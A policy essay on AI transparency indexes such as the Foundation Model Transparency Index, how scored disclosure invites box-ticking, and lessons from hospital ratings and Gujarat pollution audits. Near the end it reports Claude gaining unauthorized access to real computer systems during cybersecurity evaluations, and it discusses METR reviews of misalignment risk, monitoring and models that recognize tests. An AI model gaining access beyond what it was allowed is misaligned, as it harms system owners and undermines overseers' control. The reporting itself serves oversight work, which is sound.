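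Several of the same companies published fuller safety frameworks over this period. The institute links the timing to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, so the improvement is hard to attribute to voluntary scoring.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, is more optimistic. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), he said that the index's survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions and noted that more than half of the companies now answer it. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, had welcomed the five responses to the previous survey as a win for transparency. The number was still five in 2026, because Meta began to answer but xAI stopped. Answering a survey changes what a company discloses, and Tegmark gave no example of a safety practice that had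 changed as a result.

A company can also respond to a bad grade by disputing the measure. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. The objection has some merit, but it also shows that a company may respond to a failing grade without promising any changes.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* found similar unevenness in what companies publish after releasing a model. It reviewed more than 150 documents to see how 13 organizations share information on four subjects: how people use their models, the effects on society, incidents and policy violations, and user feedback. The leading organizations had made significant progress on usage but only moderate progress on incidents, and the rest had made limited progress on incidents. The public now knows more than ever about how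 people use AI, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Companies seem more willing to publish information that advertises demand for their products than information that could embarrass them.

Partnership on AI also warns that new commitments and laws increasingly let companies disclose information privately. A government that receives a private report can act on it, but customers and journalists can't, so a public index loses two of the main sources of pressure it relies on.

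It is too early to judge the newest promises. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies have until December 31 to hire outside auditors, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The 2023 commitments included no way to check whether companies kept them, so the auditors could be an important difference if the companies give them enough access.

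### From disclosure to model behaviour

As of December 2026, no published study appears to show that a disclosure prompted by an index changed how an AI model behaves. The studies of FMTI measure what companies publish, and nobody seems to have tested whether those companies' models became safer after the disclosures.

In the 2024 edition, AI21 Labs tripled its score from 25 to 75 even though the researchers assessed the same model, Jurassic-2, both times. The company gained the extra 50 points by disclosing more about the model. Writing those answers may have led AI21 Labs to build its next model more carefully, but the score provides no evidence either way.

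Disclosure could plausibly lead to safer models when a company has to do new work to answer a question. Bommasani and colleagues found that developers sometimes left an answer blank because they didn't have the information and producing it would have been expensive. A company that runs its first serious risk test to earn a point may find a fault and fix it, which it won't do by copying an existing policy into a form.

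There is better evidence that publicly testing how AI systems behave can change their behaviour. In a study published in 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that face-analysis systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii made far more errors on some demographic groups than on others. About a year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three systems, along with systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't named. Bommasani and colleagues recount that the three companies named in the first study had reduced their gaps considerably, while the gaps at Amazon and Kairos were about as large as those the first study had found.

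That comparison is small, and the companies named in the first study knew which kind of test they had failed, so they may have improved more on that test than in general use. But the results for Amazon and Kairos give a rough idea of what would have happened without the publicity. Unlike a transparency index, the study made the companies' errors public, so IBM, Microsoft and Megvii could improve their results only by making fewer errors, not by publishing a better explanation of them.

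Researchers could test a transparency index in a similar way. They could take 20 developers that no index has scored, score 10 of them at random this year and the other 10 next year, and run the same private safety tests on all 20 developers' models before and after the first 10 are scored.

Even this experiment could easily miss a modest effect. Suppose that refusal rates for harmful requests change from one year to the next with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' average changes would then be

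$$15\times\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{10}+\tfrac{1}{10}}\approx 6.7$$

The scored companies would have to improve by about 14 points more than the others for the result to be statistically significant. If scoring raised refusal rates by 5 points, a worthwhile gain, the experiment would usually fail to detect it. The researchers could narrow the uncertainty by testing several models from each developer, but there may be too few major developers to measure a small effect precisely.

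## How scored disclosure turns into box-ticking

Scoring can also change companies for the worse. A developer that wants a higher transparency score can look for the easiest answers that earn points and have its safety staff write them. Its score would rise, but readers would learn little of use and its models would be no safer. Some hospitals, nursing homes and factories have responded to ratings in roughly this way. There is less evidence that AI companies do this, except when they call their models open.

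### Four versions of Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. It calls what someone cares about the goal, *G*, and what stands in for it the metric, *M*. With a transparency index, *M* is a company's score, and *G* could be how well informed the public is or how safe the company's models are.

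In the regressional version, the metric is simply the goal plus random noise:

$$M = G + \text{noise}$$

Choosing the company with the highest score also selects for noise, such as having an employee who is good at filling in forms, so the company's true standing is probably lower than its score suggests. If noise accounted for half of the variance in the 2025 FMTI scores, which average 41, the best estimate of the true value behind IBM's 95 would be 41 + 0.5 × (95 − 41) = 68. IBM would still be the best guess for first place, but with a smaller lead. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, says this version of the problem seems the easiest to beat, because a reader who knows how noisy a metric is can correct for it.

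In the extremal version of Goodhart's law, a metric may stop tracking its goal in the usual way when values are unusually high or low. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that measures wind speed correctly until the wind exceeds what it was built for. The AI companies with both an FMTI score and a safety grade scored between 14 and 46 on the FMTI, so a reader who assumes that the same pattern continues up to IBM's 95 is extrapolating. Only IBM earned points for naming its licensed data sources and releasing its training code, neither of which has an obvious connection to how a model behaves.

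In the causal version, the people who rely on a metric change its value without affecting the goal, like a teacher who raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything. The FMTI team may have done this in a mild form in 2025, when it first gave companies an example of a good answer for each indicator. Wan and colleagues report that almost every answer from IBM copies the format of the example. A precise, well-organized answer used to suggest that a company kept good records, but it may now show only that the company read the example carefully, even though nobody acted in bad faith.

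The adversarial version involves people with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant recall a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so some people began to breed them. The first edition of FMTI created a similar opportunity by giving points to developers that explicitly said they did not share certain information. Bommasani and colleagues warned at the time that companies might exploit this by explaining their lack of disclosure instead of sharing the information.

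A critical post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional one doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is relevant here because companies choose to tick boxes, whereas the regressional category covers random noise in the scores, which would mislead readers even if every company answered sincerely.

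How much damage this does depends on the gap between the metric and the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the metric higher eventually stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps occur. If they are fairly common, the highest scores may come mostly from large gaps and be a poor measure of the goal. FMTI limits this risk by capping each question at one point, but a trick that worked on dozens of questions could still produce a large gap.

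### Why effort moves to the measured task

Box-ticking can do harm even if every answer is true, because it takes time away from other work. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores neglects their curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

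Suppose a developer's safety team has 10 weeks before a release. It spends *d* weeks on documentation, which an index scores, and *t* weeks on testing the model, which no outsider sees. The developer's benefit is

$$a\sqrt{d} + 2\sqrt{t}$$

where *a* is how much the developer gains from documentation. The square roots mean that each extra week on a task is worth less than the one before. The developer does best when *d*/*t* = (*a*/2)². If the team finds 5√*t* faults in *t* weeks of testing, a stronger reward for documentation has these effects:

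| Reward for documentation | Weeks on documentation | Weeks on testing | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1 (no index) | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| *a* = 2 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| *a* = 4 | 8 | 2 | 7 |

The documentation gets better as the reward rises, but the team finds half as many faults, all without the developer lying to anyone. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage than to reward only the part of a job it can measure.

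Rewarding documentation reduces testing only if the two tasks compete for the same time. A company could hire more people to write the documentation, so testing need not suffer. The reward could even increase testing, for example if writing down a test procedure makes the next test quicker to run. No published study appears to show how AI companies staff their transparency reports, so outsiders can't tell which case is more common.

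An index can reduce the problem by scoring the testing itself, as FMTI does by giving developers a point for evaluating their models' risks before release. But a developer earns the same point for a week of testing as for six months, so the index doesn't reward thoroughness.

### Heart surgeons, nursing homes and factories

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill its patients were. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992, and both states also published figures for individual surgeons. A hospital could improve its figures by operating better, or by turning away patients its doctors knew were more likely to die than the adjustment accounted for.

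For example, a hypothetical hospital operates on 80 healthier patients, of whom 2% die, and 20 sicker ones, of whom 20% die, so it expects 5.6 deaths per 100 patients. If it turns away 10 of the sicker patients, it expects 3.6 deaths among the remaining 90, and its death rate falls from 5.6% to 4%. But if 40% of the patients it turned away die without the operation, expected deaths among the original 100 rise from 5.6 to 7.6.

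In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues found signs of the same thing in the records of elderly American patients from 1987 to 1994. Compared with hospitals in other states, those in New York and Pennsylvania began to operate on healthier people. Bypass patients' hospital use in the year before surgery, a measure of how ill they had been, fell by 3.7% to 5.3%. Their death rate in the year after surgery also fell by about one percentage point. Earlier studies had taken such a fall as evidence that publishing the figures saved lives.

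But that death rate covers only the patients whom surgeons accepted, so Dranove and colleagues also followed about 1.8 million people admitted with heart attacks, because hospitals have little choice about whom to admit in an emergency. Among those who had been in hospital in the previous year, the share readmitted with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, against a base rate of 9.4%. Some estimates also show more deaths in this group. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the published figures.

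The study covers at most the first four years of publication, and Dranove and colleagues caution that hospitals might improve in the longer run. They also found one benefit: more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals. As a remedy, they suggest rating hospitals on everyone with a given illness, including people who never get an operation. A developer choosing which of its risk tests to publish has much the same freedom as a surgeon choosing which patients to accept. An index could limit the developer's freedom by naming the tests in advance.

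While surgeons could improve their figures without misreporting anything, US nursing homes could simply inflate theirs, because they supplied much of the data for their own ratings. Since 2008 the federal government has given each home one to five stars, based in the early years on inspectors' findings and the homes' own figures on staffing and residents' health. In *Winning at All Costs* (2018), Xu Han, Niam Yaraghi and Ram Gopal studied Californian homes from 2009 to 2013. Homes that gained stars also tended to become more profitable, and the researchers identified 6% to 8.5% of homes as likely to have inflated their reports. That estimate comes from a statistical model, so it doesn't prove that any particular home cheated.

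In 2020, Prachi Sanghavi, Shengyuan Pan and Daryl Caudry checked homes' reports more directly by comparing them with medical bills. The homes had reported only 57.5% of the 150,828 falls with major injuries that appeared in the bills. Carelessness could explain part of the gap, but underreporting made the homes look safer whatever the reason. FMTI also has to rely on companies for some facts that outsiders can't see, such as how much energy they used to train a model.

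Researchers call it "decoupling" when an organization adopts a policy on paper but its daily practice stays the same. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann found that some facilities already certified under ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, had implemented it much better than others, and that the poor implementers had worse environmental performance. A buyer who saw only the certificate couldn't tell the two groups apart.

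That finding is compatible with Potoski and Prakash's evidence that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. If half of the certified facilities cut their emissions by 20% and the rest did nothing, the average would still fall by 10%. A transparency index could likewise lead some companies to do real safety work and others only to write about it, and a study of the average effect would not show the difference.

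### Cheap points and long answers

An AI developer that wanted points without much work would start with the easiest ones. All thirteen companies in the 2025 index earned points for publishing a change log, terms of use and rules on who may use their models and for what. For each of 19 indicators, at least nine of the thirteen companies earned the point. Only one of those 19 concerns training data, computing power or other inputs. Companies satisfy it by naming their computing provider, which Wan and colleagues consider especially easy for most companies to do.

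Box-ticking would produce this pattern, but companies would publish most of these documents anyway. Terms of use, for example, help a developer defend itself in court. No documented case shows a developer choosing what to disclose based on which points were easiest to earn, so box-ticking remains only a possible explanation.

The evidence of vague answers is better. In 2024, AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 768 Nvidia A100 chips and 2,048 of Google's TPUv4 chips. In 2025, it said it had used about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% from Nvidia and 40% from Google. The second answer is less precise, but Wan and colleagues report that it received the same score. Because only one point is available, a company can give less detail without losing that point, as long as its answer still meets the threshold.

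The scorers did refuse a point to some long answers that lacked the necessary facts, including one from AI21 Labs and one from Amazon. AI21 Labs wrote in 2025 that its computing providers had sustainability programmes, but gave no figures for energy use or carbon emissions. Amazon wrote that it did not publish a protocol for new versions of its Nova models, but that its cloud service assigned each model a "lifecycle stage".

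The length of companies' answers is poor evidence of evasion. Answers have generally become longer, but Wan and colleagues attribute this largely to their own instruction that companies make each answer complete in itself instead of referring readers to other documents. The longer answers also address the questions more directly than the older ones did.

Some points require little information by design. A company can earn a point for a missing figure by naming whoever holds it. This rule is fair to a developer that rents its computers, but it also lets two companies earn the same point when only one has told the public anything about, for example, energy use.

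### Choosing favourable tests

Companies publish much more about what their models can do than about what could go wrong. Twelve of the thirteen companies published capability tests when they released their models, but only four published risk tests. Wan and colleagues note that capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could encourage lawsuits. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat their capability tests.

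A developer could also run ten safety tests and publish only the three with the best results. It would probably still get the point for FMTI's indicator on risk evaluation, which doesn't require a list of every test the developer ran. There is no documented case of a company doing this to raise its FMTI score.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models before releasing Llama 4 on LMArena, a capability leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes. LMArena disputed parts of the study. Developers could choose which results to make public, and that choice can raise a published score substantially even if all the versions are equally good. If the measured scores of 27 such versions vary only by chance, the highest will on average be about two standard deviations above the true value. If the standard deviation were 10 points,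 the developer could publish a score about 20 points too high.

No company in the 2025 index adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its capability tests, so readers can't tell how far to trust the capability results for which twelve companies earned points. This doesn't show that anyone gamed FMTI, because every company lost the point for disclosing overlap.

### Calling a model open

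Open-washing, or claiming openness that a model lacks, is the best-documented of these practices. In July 2025 the privacy company Proton launched its AI assistant, Lumo, and advertised its code as fully open source. Dingemanse (2025) assessed Lumo for the European Open Source AI Index and called it the least open "open" assistant the index had ever added. Proton had not said which models Lumo used.

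Proton replied that Lumo was a service that used open models, not a model itself. Its privacy policy listed four, including Ai2's Olmo 2, an earlier version of one of the most open models available. Dingemanse then looked for Lumo's code and found only the code for its mobile and web apps. Proton hadn't released Lumo's system prompt or its method for choosing which model answers a question. Dingemanse compared this with calling Windows open source because Microsoft has published the code for one of its components.

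Proton's reply has some merit, since a service built from several models doesn't fit easily into an index of models, and Dingemanse accepted that Lumo might not belong there. But a user who read that the code was fully open source would reasonably expect to be able to check how the assistant handled a question, and the app code alone doesn't allow that.

Meta's Llama 3.1 is a less extreme case. Dingemanse (2024) compared it with BLOOMZ, a model from the research collaboration BigScience, because both developers called their models open source. BigScience released the code for training and running BLOOMZ and documented its data in detail. Meta released the weights to people who filled in a consent form, along with scripts for running the model, but not the training code. It described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. It also withheld more than a million human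 judgements it had used to fine-tune the model. Dingemanse concluded that Llama was at best an open-weights model.

An index can discourage this kind of claim. According to Dingemanse, Mistral stopped calling its models "open source" and adopted the more accurate "open weights" after pressure from the people behind the European index. Proton's claim about Lumo did not improve its score, and the index ranked Lumo last. A graded index makes it harder for companies to exploit the reputation of the word "open" because it checks each part of a release separately, though customers who never look at the index will still see only the advertisement.

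The label "open source" can also bring legal advantages. The EU AI Act exempts providers from some documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on how to use it. They must still publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, and the exemption doesn't cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), by Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, examined the likely effects and surveyed more than 45 systems. It found that many developers called models "open source" that were open-weights at best, and that many withheld information about training data in ways that helped them avoid legal and scientific scrutiny.

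Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned against judging a model's openness by a single feature such as its licence, because a company could meet that condition and withhold everything else. In 2025, European Commission guidelines narrowed the EU AI Act's open-source exemption by ruling out licences with certain restrictions on use. That seems to exclude Llama, because Meta's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. The guidelines make the open-source label harder to abuse but don't require exempt providers to publish their full training data.

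### Whether companies game FMTI

FMTI scores depend heavily on how much effort companies put into writing their reports and responding to their draft scores. Both a company trying to game the index and one that sincerely wanted to inform the public would make this effort.

Six indicators help to separate the two explanations, because a company can earn them only by publicly releasing something, such as its weights, code or terms of use. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these six, and the others averaged 3.5. Every company earned the points for terms of use and change log, so the averages on the other four indicators, 2.6 and 1.5, are more informative.

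The companies that wrote reports therefore did release more, which good form-filling alone can't explain. But their advantage on those four indicators is about 1.7 to 1, compared with 2.2 to 1 on the whole index. Some of the remaining advantage probably comes from the reports themselves. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point, compared with 17% of the indicators on the model and 22% of those on its use. Six indicators are a small sample, so these ratios are rough.

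Companies seem to gain few points just by contesting their scores. In 2023, when FMTI counted only information that was already public, eight of the ten companies contested their draft scores. *AI's big players all flunked a major transparency assessment of their LLMs* (Lazzaro, 2023) reported that these companies asked for 8.75 more points on average and got 1.25. Gains were much larger in 2025, after companies could also add new information. The two editions differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that companies gained mainly by telling the scorers more.

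IBM's report contains evidence for both views. Its answers copy the examples' format, and the risk results it quotes are for an older Granite model. But IBM also disclosed that its model cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final pre-training run. Writer was the only other company to disclose its model's cost, and outsiders can hardly estimate such figures. A company that only wanted to look transparent could have disclosed less revealing information.

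Most companies don't seem to care enough about their scores to game them, which is the strongest evidence against widespread gaming. Seven of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 lost points, and half as many companies wrote reports in the second year. Amazon acknowledged that it did not publish the information for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30. A company determined to raise its score would at least have given token answers. Gaming could become more common if customers or governments began to tie money to the scores, as they did with nursing homes' star ratings.

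### The index team's reply

Bommasani and colleagues anticipated most of these criticisms in the first edition. They wrote that readers might mistake a transparent company for a responsible one. For example, a developer earns the point for disclosing wages if it reports paying its data labelers one cent an hour, but not if it pays them $20 an hour and keeps that private. They also warned of "transparency-washing", in which a company uses disclosure to persuade the public that its models are safe or to argue against stricter regulation.

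They also acknowledged several weaknesses in the scoring. When a company deserved about half a point, they usually rounded up, so some scores were higher than the documents warranted. They admitted that developers could game the index by adding minor details on easy questions, and advised readers to use it alongside other measures of a company's conduct.

They support publishing the index anyway because of how they expect people to use it. They believe some companies withhold information without having decided to, and that a list of questions could prompt them to decide. They also expect legislators to borrow the index's definitions and see where companies disclose least. They argue that even a performative disclosure is a useful first step, because outsiders can then examine the practice behind it. In the wages example, a journalist could write about the company that pays one cent.

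This is a good defence of the index as a source of information, but a weaker one of the total score, because a journalist needs the wage itself and can't learn it from a point. It also holds only if companies disclose facts specific enough for someone to criticize, such as the wage, rather than a statement that a cloud provider has a sustainability programme.

### Changing the questions

To fix this weakness, the team made some questions stricter in 2025, a change Wan and colleagues call "raising the bar". For example, a description of a model's capabilities as broad as "text generation" no longer earns a point. A company that claims outsiders can repeat an evaluation now has to publish the code and prompts, whereas earlier editions left unclear what was enough.

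When an index introduces new questions, companies that had learned to satisfy the old ones without saying much lose points. New questions also let the index cover subjects that didn't matter before, such as training data generated by other models. But the improvement is temporary, because companies can learn to satisfy the new questions too. The more precisely a question states what earns the point, the easier it is for a company to disclose only that.

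The cost is that scores from different years are no longer comparable. A comparison based on the nine unchanged indicators alone would be very imprecise. Suppose a company discloses half of everything an index could ask about, and the questions are a random sample of those things. Its score on 100 questions would have a standard error of

$$100\times\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{100}} = 5$$

points. With nine questions, the standard error would be about 17 points, so even a large change in the company's openness could go unnoticed.

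Keeping 30 questions fixed and changing the other 70 would reduce the standard error on the fixed part to about 9 points. The team could instead score every company on both the old and new questions in the year of a change, which would show how much of any fall in scores came from changing the questions. That would nearly double the scoring work, and two people already judge each of the 1,300 answers. Fixed questions also give companies more time to find the acceptable answer that takes the least effort, so the best questions to keep are those a company can answer only by doing the underlying work, such as measuring how much of its test data also appears in its training data.

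## Outside verification and legal duties to disclose

An index could make points harder to earn by having someone outside the company check each answer. This helps only if the checker reports honestly, and a checker who depends on the company for the next contract has a reason not to. The best evidence on solving this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

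Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit that includes measurements of their air and water pollution. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. On paper, an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work, and a factory that filed nothing could lose its water and electricity. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the audits were accurate and whether different rules would improve them.

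Working with the state's pollution regulator, they took 473 factories in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half of them to follow new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover real measurements. The other factories paid about 24,000 rupees, less than an honest audit was likely to cost.
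- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. The table covers all the pollutants and is derived from the study's estimates.

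| Readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference (false reports of compliance) | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules therefore cut false reports by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement can't have come only from better auditors choosing the better-paid work.

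In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by the way the regulator punished factories, which gave the worst polluters the most reason to cut pollution once audits were honest. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

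The estimate for pollution is less reliable than the one for false reports, because capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it. The experiment also tested the four rules together, so its results don't separate the effect of each one. However, reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Two years may also have been too short for factories and auditors to find ways around the new rules, such as colluding with the colleges.

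### METR's reviews of Anthropic

No comparable experiment on AI companies appears to exist. The closest thing is a series of reviews in which the nonprofit evaluator METR examined what Anthropic has written about the risks of its own models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) was low as of July. Its eight main claims covered the models' abilities (for example, that they were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities), whether the models had bad goals, and the monitoring and security that would limit any harm.

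Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Limited capability will eventually stop being a reason for reassurance, because each new generation of models is more capable, while good safeguards could protect against later models too.

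The reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who scored the public report could not have known this. On the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Anthropic would earn the same points for describing its monitoring whether it worked well or badly.

Public documents can also make a safe model look less safe than it is. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR found the survey too small and its questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report's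 evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

In a third review, METR also judged the conclusion separately from the argument for it. METR had access to extensive non-public data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found that those models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set.

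Three reviews of one company can't show how often public documents mislead. They also provide no evidence about companies that have never let reviewers in, whose documents could be less accurate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The October review was also a weaker check than a Gujarat back-check, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its own report and took no measurements themselves. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments.

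Preparing for an outside check can reveal problems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), while collecting material to share with METR in August, the company noticed that the scan had missed some transcripts. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

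### What current rules require

Rules on AI disclosure can require a company to publish something, to let someone verify it, or to achieve a particular result. Most existing rules require publication or private reports to a regulator, and rules requiring verification are only beginning to appear.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What companies must disclose | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|
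| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Act binding, Code voluntary | Summary of training data to the public, detailed risk reports to regulators | Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, incidents (to the state) | Companies must describe any use of outside evaluators |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Safety framework, incidents (to the state) | No annual audit requirement |
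| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to California and New York | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Roadmap for technical safety controls | Companies to hire auditors by December 31, 2026 |

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show they comply by following the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Under the Code, developers send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of these models but must publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. Regulators may therefore learn much that a public index can't score. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules on these models.

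California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, including the results. They may remove trade secrets and security details if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

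New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

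None of these rules appears to require a model to reach a particular test score. The Code of Practice comes closest, because developers that follow it may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. But they write their own criteria for making that judgment.

The White House deadlines are the most immediate. Stan reports that by December 31 the six companies must also form internal teams to monitor safety and announce a timeline for technical controls. They must set minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company is to hire its own auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old rules.

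The state laws may not survive in their present form. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic wrote, which would have overridden much state law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the draft better, and pointed out that it had supported SB 53 and argued for a stronger version.

### How a duty to disclose changes a score

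When disclosure is voluntary, the decision to publish can itself be informative. Suppose that half of all developers are safe, and that 60% of the safe ones publish their risk tests but only 20% of the unsafe ones do. Someone who knows only that a developer has published can work out that

$$P(\text{safe}\mid\text{publishes})=\frac{0.5\times0.6}{0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.2}=0.75$$

For a silent developer the chance is one in three. If a law then makes every developer publish, publishing no longer distinguishes them, and the chance returns to 50% for each. An indicator that every developer satisfies adds a point to every score, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

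But readers can now compare what developers publish. Suppose the law also requires every developer to take the same test, which 90% of safe developers pass and 30% of unsafe ones pass. A developer that passes has a 75% probability of being safe, and one that fails has a 12.5% probability. Readers can no longer infer anything from a developer's silence, but the test results are better evidence and cover every developer, not only those that volunteered.

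Required disclosure works only if the contents are comparable. The American study of workplace safety certificates could compare injuries because the law made workplaces answer the same survey. SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework and choose its own assessments, so two companies can comply without giving readers any figures to compare. A regulator could fix this by naming a few tests that every developer must run and report in the same format.

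A legal duty would also remove some score differences that have little to do with safety. For example, the EU requires companies to publish a summary of their training data. If every company selling in Europe publishes at least this summary, the wide gaps between companies on that subject should narrow, and total scores will depend more on other subjects.

Companies may respond to a legal duty by disclosing only what the law requires. Mowshowitz lists a complaint from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic created a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. Calvin says the compliance document contains nothing binding on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Companies have a reason to keep their legal promises narrow, since they can be fined for breaking them. An index that scored only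 the legal document would miss the company's other promises, and one that gave both equal credit would not distinguish promises a court can enforce from those the company can drop.

### Four changes to the design of a score

An index, or a regulator that used one, could make points harder to earn without being safe in at least four ways.

| Change | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score the results of tests, not their publication | Running the same tests on every model | Models may recognize the tests |
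| Keep test items private | Writing new items as old ones leak | Outsiders can't check whether the questions are good |
| Assign auditors to companies | A central fund, and access to confidential material | Few people are qualified |
| Penalize false statements | Investigations and court cases | Someone has to discover the falsehood |

If transparency scores took test results into account, an alarming finding would no longer earn as many points as a reassuring one. But companies that ran their own tests would then have a stronger reason to choose easy tests or hide bad results. Results should therefore count only when someone outside the company has run or repeated the test.

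Private test questions, like those Gray Swan uses for its cheating benchmark, prevent a developer from training a model on the exact questions. The protection is incomplete for closed models, because a tester has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could keep them. Testers can retire questions after use, but writing good replacements takes skilled people. They can also let an independent panel inspect the questions in confidence, which would partly answer the complaint that nobody can check them.

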